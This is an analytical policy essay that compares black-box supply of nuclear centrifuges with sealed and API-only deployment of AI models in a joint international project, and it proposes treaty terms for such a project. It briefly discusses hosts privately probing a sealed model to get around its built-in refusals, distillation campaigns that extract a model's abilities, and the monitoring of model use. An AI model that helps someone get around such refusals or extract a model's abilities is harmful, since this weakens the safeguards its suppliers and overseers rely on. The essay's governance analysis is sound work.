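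Some companies are trying to make models more like machines. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from Taalas that have a model's weights permanently built into their transistors. Each chip can run only that model, but it generates about 17,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an ordinary AI chip. The host could no longer copy the model simply by copying a file, but it would still possess hardware containing all the weights, so the protection would depend on how hard it is to read them from the silicon.

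Sealed deployment of a model is riskier for the supplier than black-box supply of centrifuges. Russia kept its centrifuges in China closed mainly with a casing and a set of rules, and even a host that got past both would have needed years to build a working plant from what it learned. A state that extracts a model's weights can use them almost immediately, and the supplier may never find out.

An API avoids the risk of a hostile host, but the weights can still leak from the supplier. RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) said that no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. That assessment is two years old, but any company would find the higher levels difficult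 to reach alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cited RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop theft by determined states without government help.

Khan got access to secret designs because a subcontractor gave him work on them. Such access should be easier to limit in an AI project. Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories would not require direct access to the full weights of the leading model. But every sealed copy abroad adds another building and another group of technicians to protect.

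### What happens when the supplier objects

The black-box precedent is most useful for predicting what a host would keep after a dispute with its supplier. If ETC refused to sell France more centrifuges, the ones at Tricastin would keep running. An API user loses the model as soon as the provider cuts off access, as happened in Europe when Anthropic switched off its two newest models on the evening of the American order.

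A sealed model can behave like a delivered centrifuge or like API access, depending on its design. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard proposed by the company OPAQUE that would let a model's owner withdraw access after delivery. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of signed records from real chips, so it did not show that the method works on actual hardware. If the method does work, a member country could have the servers in its own capital and still lose the model when the supplier declined to renew permission.

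An air-gapped model can keep running because no order from abroad can reach it. But working memory loses its contents without electricity, so Cirrascale's version of Gemini disappears when somebody disconnects the power. The operator then has to decrypt the weights again to restart it. A host that controls the key service can do this during a dispute, but if the supplier controls the service, the host could lose the model in a power cut.

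The chip maker may also have some influence. Gekker and colleagues pointed out that in existing systems the hardware vendor controls the cryptographic keys by default. A European project that ran its model on NVIDIA's chips could therefore depend on an American company to confirm that its servers were genuine. The US government might be able to interrupt that service even if no American had helped train the model.

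Finding another hardware vendor would be difficult. Belfield compared AI hardware with the equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Each nuclear item had 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain had only one to three companies. Sealed deployment can remove the model supplier's ability to switch the model off and still leave the host dependent on a company outside the project.

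A buyer of enrichment is better protected than an API user in one respect, because it can store several years' worth of fuel. An API user can keep the answers it has received, including finished software or a list of flaws to repair, but it cannot stockpile answers to questions that have not come up yet.

### What the product reveals

A fuel customer can learn almost nothing about a centrifuge from the enriched uranium it produces, whereas an AI model's answers show how the model responds to particular problems. Through distillation, a developer can use those answers to give a weaker model some of the stronger model's abilities without seeing the original weights.

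Distillation is often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. In the same announcement, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

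Anthropic's later accusations involved much larger numbers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September, the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so the totals should not be added.

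Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and claimed that it had greatly reduced the time and money needed to train competitive models.

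China rejects the allegations, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported. The evidence comes mostly from the companies that say they lost out and from their government. At least one detail of the official account looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Later versions of V3 might explain the discrepancy, but R1 came out in early 2025. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much ability passed from one model to another. But if Anthropic attributed the exchanges correctly, they show that excluding a company from a service does not reliably stop it from collecting the service's output.

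Distillation is a slower and less complete way to acquire a model than stealing its weights, because a developer that distills a model still needs its own researchers and computing power. China may have learned from running Russian centrifuge plants in a similar way, with its existing skills helping it gain more than an unprepared host would have. But China needed the plants on its own soil to learn from them, whereas a developer can distill a model from another continent.

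A supplier would find it especially hard to recognise distillation by a member of a joint project. Alibaba's alleged traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about as many as a government would generate if 100,000 officials each sent 30 ordinary requests. High volume would therefore be weak evidence of distillation, and the member would not need fraudulent accounts because it would be entitled to use the service. But it would have far more to lose than an anonymous customer if the other members found out.

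An honest member could also become a source of training material. Uren described a grey market in which resellers give Chinese customers access to American models and sell records of their conversations to model developers. Some of those customers are students, professors and programmers with no interest in distillation. A member would have to protect its archive of answers much as it protects other secrets, whereas a centrifuge designer can't learn anything from a stock of reactor fuel.

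Sealed deployment makes the problem worse. An API supplier can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but the host of an air-gapped model could query it continuously without breaking the seal or anyone outside knowing. The hardware could limit the amount or detail of the answers, but this would also make the model less useful to honest users.

Nevo contrasted this with cryptographic keys. Decades of trial and error have shown that people can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI models, and researchers have already extracted parts of an OpenAI model by querying it through an API. Gekker and colleagues called distillation an open problem even for their proposed secure module.

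### Who can see what the user is doing

A centrifuge plant could switch from producing reactor fuel to producing highly enriched uranium within days, so governments rely on inspectors to check how it is used. Inspectors measure uranium and examine equipment, but they do not need to know what the electricity from the fuel is for. A customer can buy enrichment while revealing little more than how much uranium it wants and the enrichment level.

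An API supplier can learn much more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company identified and stopped several hostile operations that used Claude, including one by a suspected Russian espionage group. Anthropic worked out which organisations the group had targeted, more than 20 in all, and what kinds of information it wanted. This is a strong argument for API-only access, since the supplier of an air-gapped model would probably have seen none of it. But foreign ministries and intelligence agencies might refuse to use such a service, because the supplier could reconstruct their work in the same way.

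Ordinary users can expose secrets without meaning to. Anthropic, an American company, alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to its model Claude and kept the answers for training. According to Xakep's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026), the rerouted requests included working login details for a Russian state agency's database and internal code from an engineer at a Chinese state company.

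The episode also shows that remote users may not know which model they are using. Uren reported that some resellers charge for a leading model and supply a cheaper one. The American agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If a supplier wrongly suspected a partner, the partner could unknowingly base decisions on degraded answers. A customer can measure the enrichment of the uranium it receives, but it is much harder to test whether a model's answers are slightly worse than they should be.

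Confidential computing could reduce both problems. Remote attestation can let the user check what software is running on the supplier's servers before sending any data. The code-hosting company GitLab (2026) offers an AI service that keeps customers' requests encrypted while a model processes them, so that no third party can read them. A joint project could protect its members' secrets this way without putting the weights in every member country.

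But a supplier that cannot read the requests has a harder time detecting distillation or attacks on other members. The supplier could use an automated monitor inside the protected area that reports only serious violations, but the members would have to trust whoever wrote the monitor's rules.

A sealed model could be built to refuse dangerous requests, just as suppliers can design a centrifuge plant to make enrichment beyond 20% difficult. The host could not easily remove the refusals while the seal held, but it could keep trying to get around them in private. An API supplier might notice after the first few attempts, whereas inspectors of a sealed deployment would need access to its records. Those records could contain the secrets that led the host to ask for a sealed model.

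### How quickly each technology ages

The plant in New Mexico began production in 2010 and will start refurbishing its older cascades in 2027. Russia expected its sixth-generation centrifuges to last about 30 years. A host can therefore use its machines for a long time before a supplier's refusal to replace them does serious damage.

AI models go out of date much faster than centrifuges. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated in 2026 that a different model had taken the lead about every seven weeks. An overtaken model can still translate a document or check a program as well as it did when it arrived, and the new leader may be only slightly better. An older model is a greater handicap in work against an opponent, such as finding software flaws before attackers do.

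A supplier may thus have leverage over the host even without a remote switch. Anthropic expected competitors to match its restricted cyber model within 6 to 12 months. If that is typical, a government with an air-gapped model that received no updates would lose much of its advantage within a year. A government whose model was built permanently into a chip would be in a worse position, because it would need new chips for every update. Sealed deployment protects the host from a sudden loss of service, but over a year or two it could leave the host almost as dependent on the supplier as an API would.

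Frequent changes in the leading developer suggest that several developers have similarly capable models, which also helps users. A country that lost access to one model might quickly find a good substitute, provided the other suppliers were not subject to the same government. In 2026, for example, Europe could still use OpenAI's models, but a wider American order could have cut off access to those too.

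The rapid ageing of AI models also partly protects the supplier. Iran was using what appeared to be 1970s Urenco technology some three decades later, whereas stolen weights would probably be well behind the leading models within a year or two. This limits the commercial damage from a theft but does less to reduce the security risk, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid can still do so after a better one appears.

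## Treaty terms applied to a joint AI project

Researchers have proposed several joint AI projects, but the proposals focus more on votes and money than on what a member could do with the finished model. The centrifuge treaties cover this in detail. Some of their terms would work well for AI, but others would be much weaker because a supplier can change or stop a model so quickly.

### What the published proposals offer members

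Three of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all the economically useful work that people do. The most concrete, by the philosopher William MacAskill, appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to chip-making (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to build the models.

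The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The second condition is more important than it looks. The other eight founding members would hold only 15% of the shares between them, and companies that bought shares would get no votes. If only the founding members' shares voted, the American share would be

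52 ÷ (52 + 15) ≈ 78%

This would pass the two-thirds test without any ally, so the requirement to persuade five other founding members would be the only real check. MacAskill's draft treaty, printed in full in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, omits that requirement.

No member would hold a usable copy of the weights. The project would encrypt them and give each founding member a part, so that decryption required two thirds of the founders. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard way to divide a key. For nine members and a threshold of six, the key k is the first term of a randomly chosen curve:

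f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each member receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore k, its value at x = 0. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, so five points reveal nothing about k.

This stops one member from taking a stored copy of the weights for itself. But a computer must decrypt the weights to use them, so once the members have agreed to start the model, the threshold no longer restrains whoever runs the computers. The plan therefore adds kill switches, which would let the founding members' leaders shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. MacAskill doubts that the US government would accept the switches, and suggests a variant in which each member owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. Either version would help members deter an American seizure of the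 project, but would not give them a working model.

The draft treaty is vague about members' ordinary use of the model. Members would receive profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy advanced chips. They would also get whatever non-members in good standing receive, including the right to buy API access to models the project has opened up. The draft doesn't guarantee them a set amount of computing, the latest version or notice before a cut-off. MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress, and he has become more hesitant about such a project since he first wrote the plan.

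In the partnership Belfield describes, the United States would make the decisions and consult its allies, who could object or leave but would probably have no formal vote. Users in member countries could reach the model through a central API. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and offer its own API. Monitors would check that these organizations did not copy the model or give it dangerous abilities.

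Belfield compares this second option to an enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. The comparison understates the risk, because a reactor uses up its fuel, while a licensed body could keep the model, copy it and run it indefinitely. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), draws a looser parallel, between enrichment plants and data centres.

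*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a company that sells shares widely abroad. Foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country, which would give them votes and a claim on profits. The shares would not give them a right to use the model, because the company would choose its customers and the host state could restrict sales. Similarly, owning shares in ETC does not entitle anyone to see the centrifuge design.

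Bostrom's safeguards mainly protect investors from seizure by the host state. The company could keep some weights and data centres abroad. Its data centres could also require regular signed messages from a group of countries to keep running. If there are M countries and the data centres need N messages, then M − N + 1 countries can stop them by withholding their messages. With nine countries and four required messages, six would have to act together.

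MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, and none of these authors bases the access rules on Urenco. He and Rose Hadshar described Intelsat in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, which a black-box arrangement would withhold. For AGI, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest full technological access for a few founders and limited access for countries that join later. Export rules can weaken such promises, as American rules did when they made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems.

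### The centrifuge terms rewritten for AI

The centrifuge treaties suggest clauses for several matters that these proposals leave open.

| Centrifuge term | Possible version for an AI project |
|---|---|
| Entitlement to supply | Each member gets the computing capacity it certifies it needs, and every new version by a fixed date |
| Non-discrimination | All members get the same version with the same settings |
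| Peaceful use | Members may not use the model for listed military purposes |
| Restricted Data procedure | A screener approved by the member checks logs and fine-tuning data before they go to the supplier |
| Research limits | Members must offer a rival model to the project before training it themselves |
| Surviving duties | Limits on use, copying and disclosure continue after a member leaves |

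The entitlement to supply is harder to honour for AI than for centrifuges. ETC can build more machines for a customer that pays for them, but a project has a fixed number of chips at any one time. If members certify that they need more computing capacity than the project has, it must ration that capacity, perhaps in proportion to what each has paid. A shared emergency such as a wave of cyberattacks would raise every member's demand at once. The Treaty of Cardiff sets no deadline for supply, but a clause for AI needs one because a few months' delay can remove much of a new model's advantage.

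Export law can also limit the promise. The Paris Agreement (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America*, 2012) requires the United States to allow transfers only "to the extent permitted by applicable treaties and United States laws and regulations". If an AI treaty used the same wording, an order like the one against Anthropic could suspend the service without breaking the treaty. Members would do better to ask for a standing export licence that the supplier state could revoke only after notice and consultation.

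It is difficult to check through an API that all members have equal versions, because a member might not notice slightly worse answers. Sealed deployment makes part of this check easy, because members can compare cryptographic fingerprints of their encrypted files. Neither arrangement shows whether the supplier is itself using a better, unannounced model. The clause should therefore apply to a version from the day the supplier's own agencies start using it, even if the supplier has not released it.

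Some projects may be designed to treat partners unequally. Belfield takes as a precedent the American F-35 fighter programme, which has three tiers of partners. A country's tier reflects how much it paid, and affects how much technology it receives and when it gets its aircraft.

A limit on military use would probably weaken more than any other treaty term if applied to an AI project. The Cardiff side letter sets a limit of 20% uranium-235, which inspectors can measure, but no comparable number exists for an AI model's answers. The same advice on moving supplies can help a hospital or an army. Bostrom notes that even systems nobody designed for war could help with military planning, logistics and cyber operations. The tritium dispute arose because it was unclear whether "peaceful, non-explosive purposes" covered indirect uses or only direct ones, and similar wording in an AI treaty would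 constantly cause such disputes.

A ban on listed users, such as defence ministries and their contractors, would be easier to apply than a ban on certain purposes. But it would block harmless work, and it would not stop a civilian agency from passing the model's answers to the army. Nuclear accountants can track an obligation from one batch of uranium to another, but they have no equivalent method for tracking a model's answer that an official has copied into a report.

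The Restricted Data procedure needs the most rewriting. At an American centrifuge plant, the screener asks whether a reading is new to the supplier, which works because the supplier already knows roughly how its machines behave. A ministry's requests to an AI model are nearly always new to the supplier, so the screener would have to ask what kind of information a record contains. Under the guide, the screener could release error codes, response times and counts of refused requests, and withhold the text of requests and answers.

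Fine-tuning is even harder to handle, because a model that a ministry has trained on its own files may reproduce parts of them, so the altered weights can contain the ministry's secrets. If an AI treaty copied Cardiff's rule on passing technology from the plants back to ETC, the supplier could demand the altered model and learn about the files. Under API-only access, screening usually comes too late, because the requests have already reached the supplier's servers. Unless confidential computing hides the requests from the supplier, the treaty can only restrict how long the supplier keeps them and what it does with them.

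Research limits may be easier to police for AI than for centrifuges. A hidden centrifuge plant uses little electricity, but training a leading model takes an enormous data centre. MacAskill's draft treaty, as printed by Forethought, requires permission for any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations. By Belfield's estimates, a run of 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations would need a cluster drawing about one gigawatt. This advantage would shrink if better methods let smaller runs produce equally capable models. A member could also distil the joint model into its own with much less computing.

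The Cardiff rule gives ETC first refusal on rival research and its results, which is less restrictive than a ban. But ETC has four months to accept the results, and at the recent rate the leading AI model would change two or three times in that time. An AI project would need to decide within weeks, or members would see the rule as a way to delay them.

Duties that continue after a member leaves are easiest to check when there is something physical to inspect, such as a worn-out centrifuge. A former API user keeps only stored answers and software that the model wrote. A duty not to train a rival model on those answers would be reasonable but very hard to check. The supplier should also have continuing duties, since it would hold years of the former member's requests.

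### One project and three disputes

Suppose three countries build a model together. Norland hosts the developer and pays 60% of the cost, while Estia pays 25% and Veland 15%. Their treaty contains the clauses in the table and copies Cardiff's rules on disputes. In one version, Estia and Veland use the model through an API on Norland's servers. In the other, each has a sealed copy in its own territory that it can run and restart without Norland's permission.

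**Norland withholds a new version.** Version 4 turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks. Norland's government blocks foreign access to it, but its own agencies start using it. Estia complains that Norland has broken the clauses on supply and equal versions.

Under sealed deployment, Estia keeps its copy of version 3 but does not get the new version. Under API-only access, Norland could also switch off version 3, as a precaution or to put pressure on Estia, so the treaty would need a rule that the existing service continues during a dispute.

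Arbitration would help Estia very little. The Treaty of Cardiff, in the copy Smith circulated, allows two months to appoint the parties' arbitrators and three months to appoint the chairman. If the case took another six months, Estia might win access to version 4 only after it was out of date. Norland might also be able to prevent the case, since Cardiff lets a government block arbitration on security grounds, and security is Norland's reason for withholding the model.

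An automatic refund would be faster. If version 4 cost $20 billion and should stay useful for a year, and Norland withheld it for six months, Estia would receive

25% × $20 billion × 6/12 = $2.5 billion

This is still too little if most of a model's value comes in its first months. But it gives Norland a reason to settle, and Estia does not have to prove the security concern false.

Splitting the decryption key, as MacAskill proposes, protects Estia less than it might expect. If two of the three members can unlock version 4, Norland needs only Veland's help, and it could offer Veland early access in return. If all three must agree, Estia has a veto, but so do the others, and any member could block another that urgently needs the model to repair its own networks.

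Veland fears an attack by a neighbour and wants to use the model to plan its air defences. The treaty bans military purposes but does not define them. Veland argues that the ban covers only the control of weapons, while Norland thinks it covers any work for the armed forces.

With an API, Norland can enforce its own interpretation by refusing the requests. Making them would also show Norland where Veland's defences are weak. Even if Norland were a close ally, Veland's generals might prefer a worse model that they could use in private. Confidential computing could hide the text of the requests from Norland, but then Norland could not tell a defence plan from a hospital plan.

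With a sealed copy, Veland can probably go ahead without telling anyone. Norland would have to rely on the model's built-in refusals and on inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives some reason for optimism about inspections, noting that states have accepted cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs, with a wide range of precautions. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, soft covers over the warheads on a missile let inspectors count them without seeing their technical features.

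An AI system could similarly report how many requests fell into each category without revealing their text. But judging whether a request has a military purpose is much harder than counting warheads, and the inspectors would have to trust the software that sorted the requests.

The ban will also be hard to defend if Norland exempts itself. The centrifuge treaties give Britain more freedom than France, but France accepted this when it had little need for the uses it gave up. Veland has a pressing need for the uses it would give up, and would probably obey a ban on attacking other countries' networks more readily than a ban on planning its own defence.

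**Estia leaves.** A new government in Estia gives a year's notice and withdraws. If the members use the API, Norland closes Estia's accounts at the end of the year. Estia keeps its stored answers but must move its services to another model. Norland keeps Estia's requests unless the treaty requires it to delete them, and neither country can easily check what the other has kept.

With a sealed copy, Estia still has a working model on the day it leaves. The treaty could require Estia to destroy the decryption keys in front of inspectors, which would make the encrypted file useless. This works only if nobody has already broken the seal and copied the weights. If Estia refuses to destroy the keys, Norland cannot reach the machines, but it can stop sending updates. Estia's model would then fall behind, though Estia would have plenty of time to find another supplier.

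Whether Estia may then build a rival depends on which treaty the project copied. The Treaty of Cardiff's research limits stop applying to a country that withdraws, so France could leave and start its own centrifuge programme if it did not misuse secrets it had received. Under MacAskill's draft, as Forethought published it, a former member could not easily escape such limits, because a country outside the project that trained a large model without permission would lose access to AI-related trade.

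The centrifuge treaties give little guidance on what happens to Estia's money if it leaves. Cardiff requires a settlement of assets and liabilities when all four governments end the treaty together, but has no such rule for when only one leaves. A member that has helped to pay for data centres in Norland should therefore negotiate a buy-out price before it joins. Another difficulty is that Estia's researchers will take home what they have learned about training models, and no clause can remove that knowledge.

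### Why a member might accept a black box

France accepted black-box centrifuges partly because it had no good alternative. European governments faced a similar choice over Intelsat. According to Forethought, they considered threatening to build a rival system, realised their technology was not good enough, and negotiated the best deal they could.

Many governments are in the same position with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no leading developer but can use its market, regional influence or rules to affect how companies deploy models. Such a government can keep a foreign model out of its market, but this does not give it a model of its own.

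A country that lacks alternatives is more likely to accept a black box, but the arrangement may still be unsafe. An API-only member is in a fairly comfortable position while several suppliers compete. Its position would become much worse if the joint project succeeded in banning all large training runs but its own, as MacAskill proposes.

The high cost of building a model is a reason to share one. Leicht estimated that an independent coalition would cost roughly $500 billion, more than 100 times the expected cost of the French centrifuge plant. But anyone can buy API access to many models as an ordinary customer, without helping to pay for their training. API-only membership is worth the extra money to a country only if it brings guaranteed capacity, a say in decisions or some protection against a cut-off.

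A share in the supplier would be less useful to members of a joint AI project. Areva received half of ETC, but in MacAskill's plan the eight founding members other than the United States would each hold less than 2% of the shares on average. Their best protection is the rule that two thirds of the founding members must agree to major decisions, which would let any four of the nine block a decision. Belfield doubts that allies would get formal votes at all.

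A blocking vote is also less useful to an API-only member than France's veto is to France. The member could use it to stop the project from releasing a model or changing its purpose, but could not use it to force the supplier to provide API access.

Trust in the treaty is the hardest condition to meet. The states that supplied France were its neighbours and long-standing partners, and France needed to trust them less, because the plant was on French soil. An API-only member would need to trust the supplier state every day, and after the American order against Anthropic it would have reason to ask for more than a promise.

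The Intelsat founders made their agreement easier to accept by treating it as temporary. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, but promised to renegotiate and later accepted a cap of 40%. A review clause could attract members to an AI project too, though it would help them only if they kept their bargaining power until the review. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that the United States would be less willing to give up influence later if its lead in AI were growing.

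### The case for and against API-only membership

The best argument for API-only membership is that the members can later change their minds and send out sealed copies, if the seals improve or the members come to trust each other. If the project began by sending out copies, it could not be sure of getting them back. If one member's copy leaked, every other member would face the consequences, including those that had guarded theirs well.

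An API also lets members get repairs and new versions without replacing hardware, and lets the project stop a dangerous use soon after finding it. If a treaty guaranteed capacity, notice and refunds, members would be in a much better position than Anthropic's European customers were in June 2026. For translation, research or routine programming, it might be reasonable to accept an occasional interruption in order to keep the weights in fewer places.

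However, an API-only member would pay an owner's share of the costs and could still lose access, as any customer could. Its treaty rights would work best in small disputes with a friendly supplier. In a serious conflict, the supplier would have the strongest motive to cut off access, and the member might not have time for arbitration. The member would also have to reveal its work to the supplier or persuade the supplier to give up most of its ability to detect misuse.

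The risk of being cut off also weakens the main reason to share a project. A prudent member would keep paying for a substitute, perhaps by training its own model or maintaining an open-weight one. If every member did this, the project would save less money, and members would have strong reasons to break the limits on rival research. France, by contrast, did not need a second enrichment plant to feel safe using ETC's machines.

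Countries will weigh these arguments differently depending on what they can offer. A small state that brings only money might accept an API with good guarantees, since it would have little chance of getting more. The Netherlands supplies chip-making machines that the leading developers cannot currently replace. It could make its cooperation conditional on receiving a sealed copy of the model, much as France used the size of its order to obtain half of ETC.
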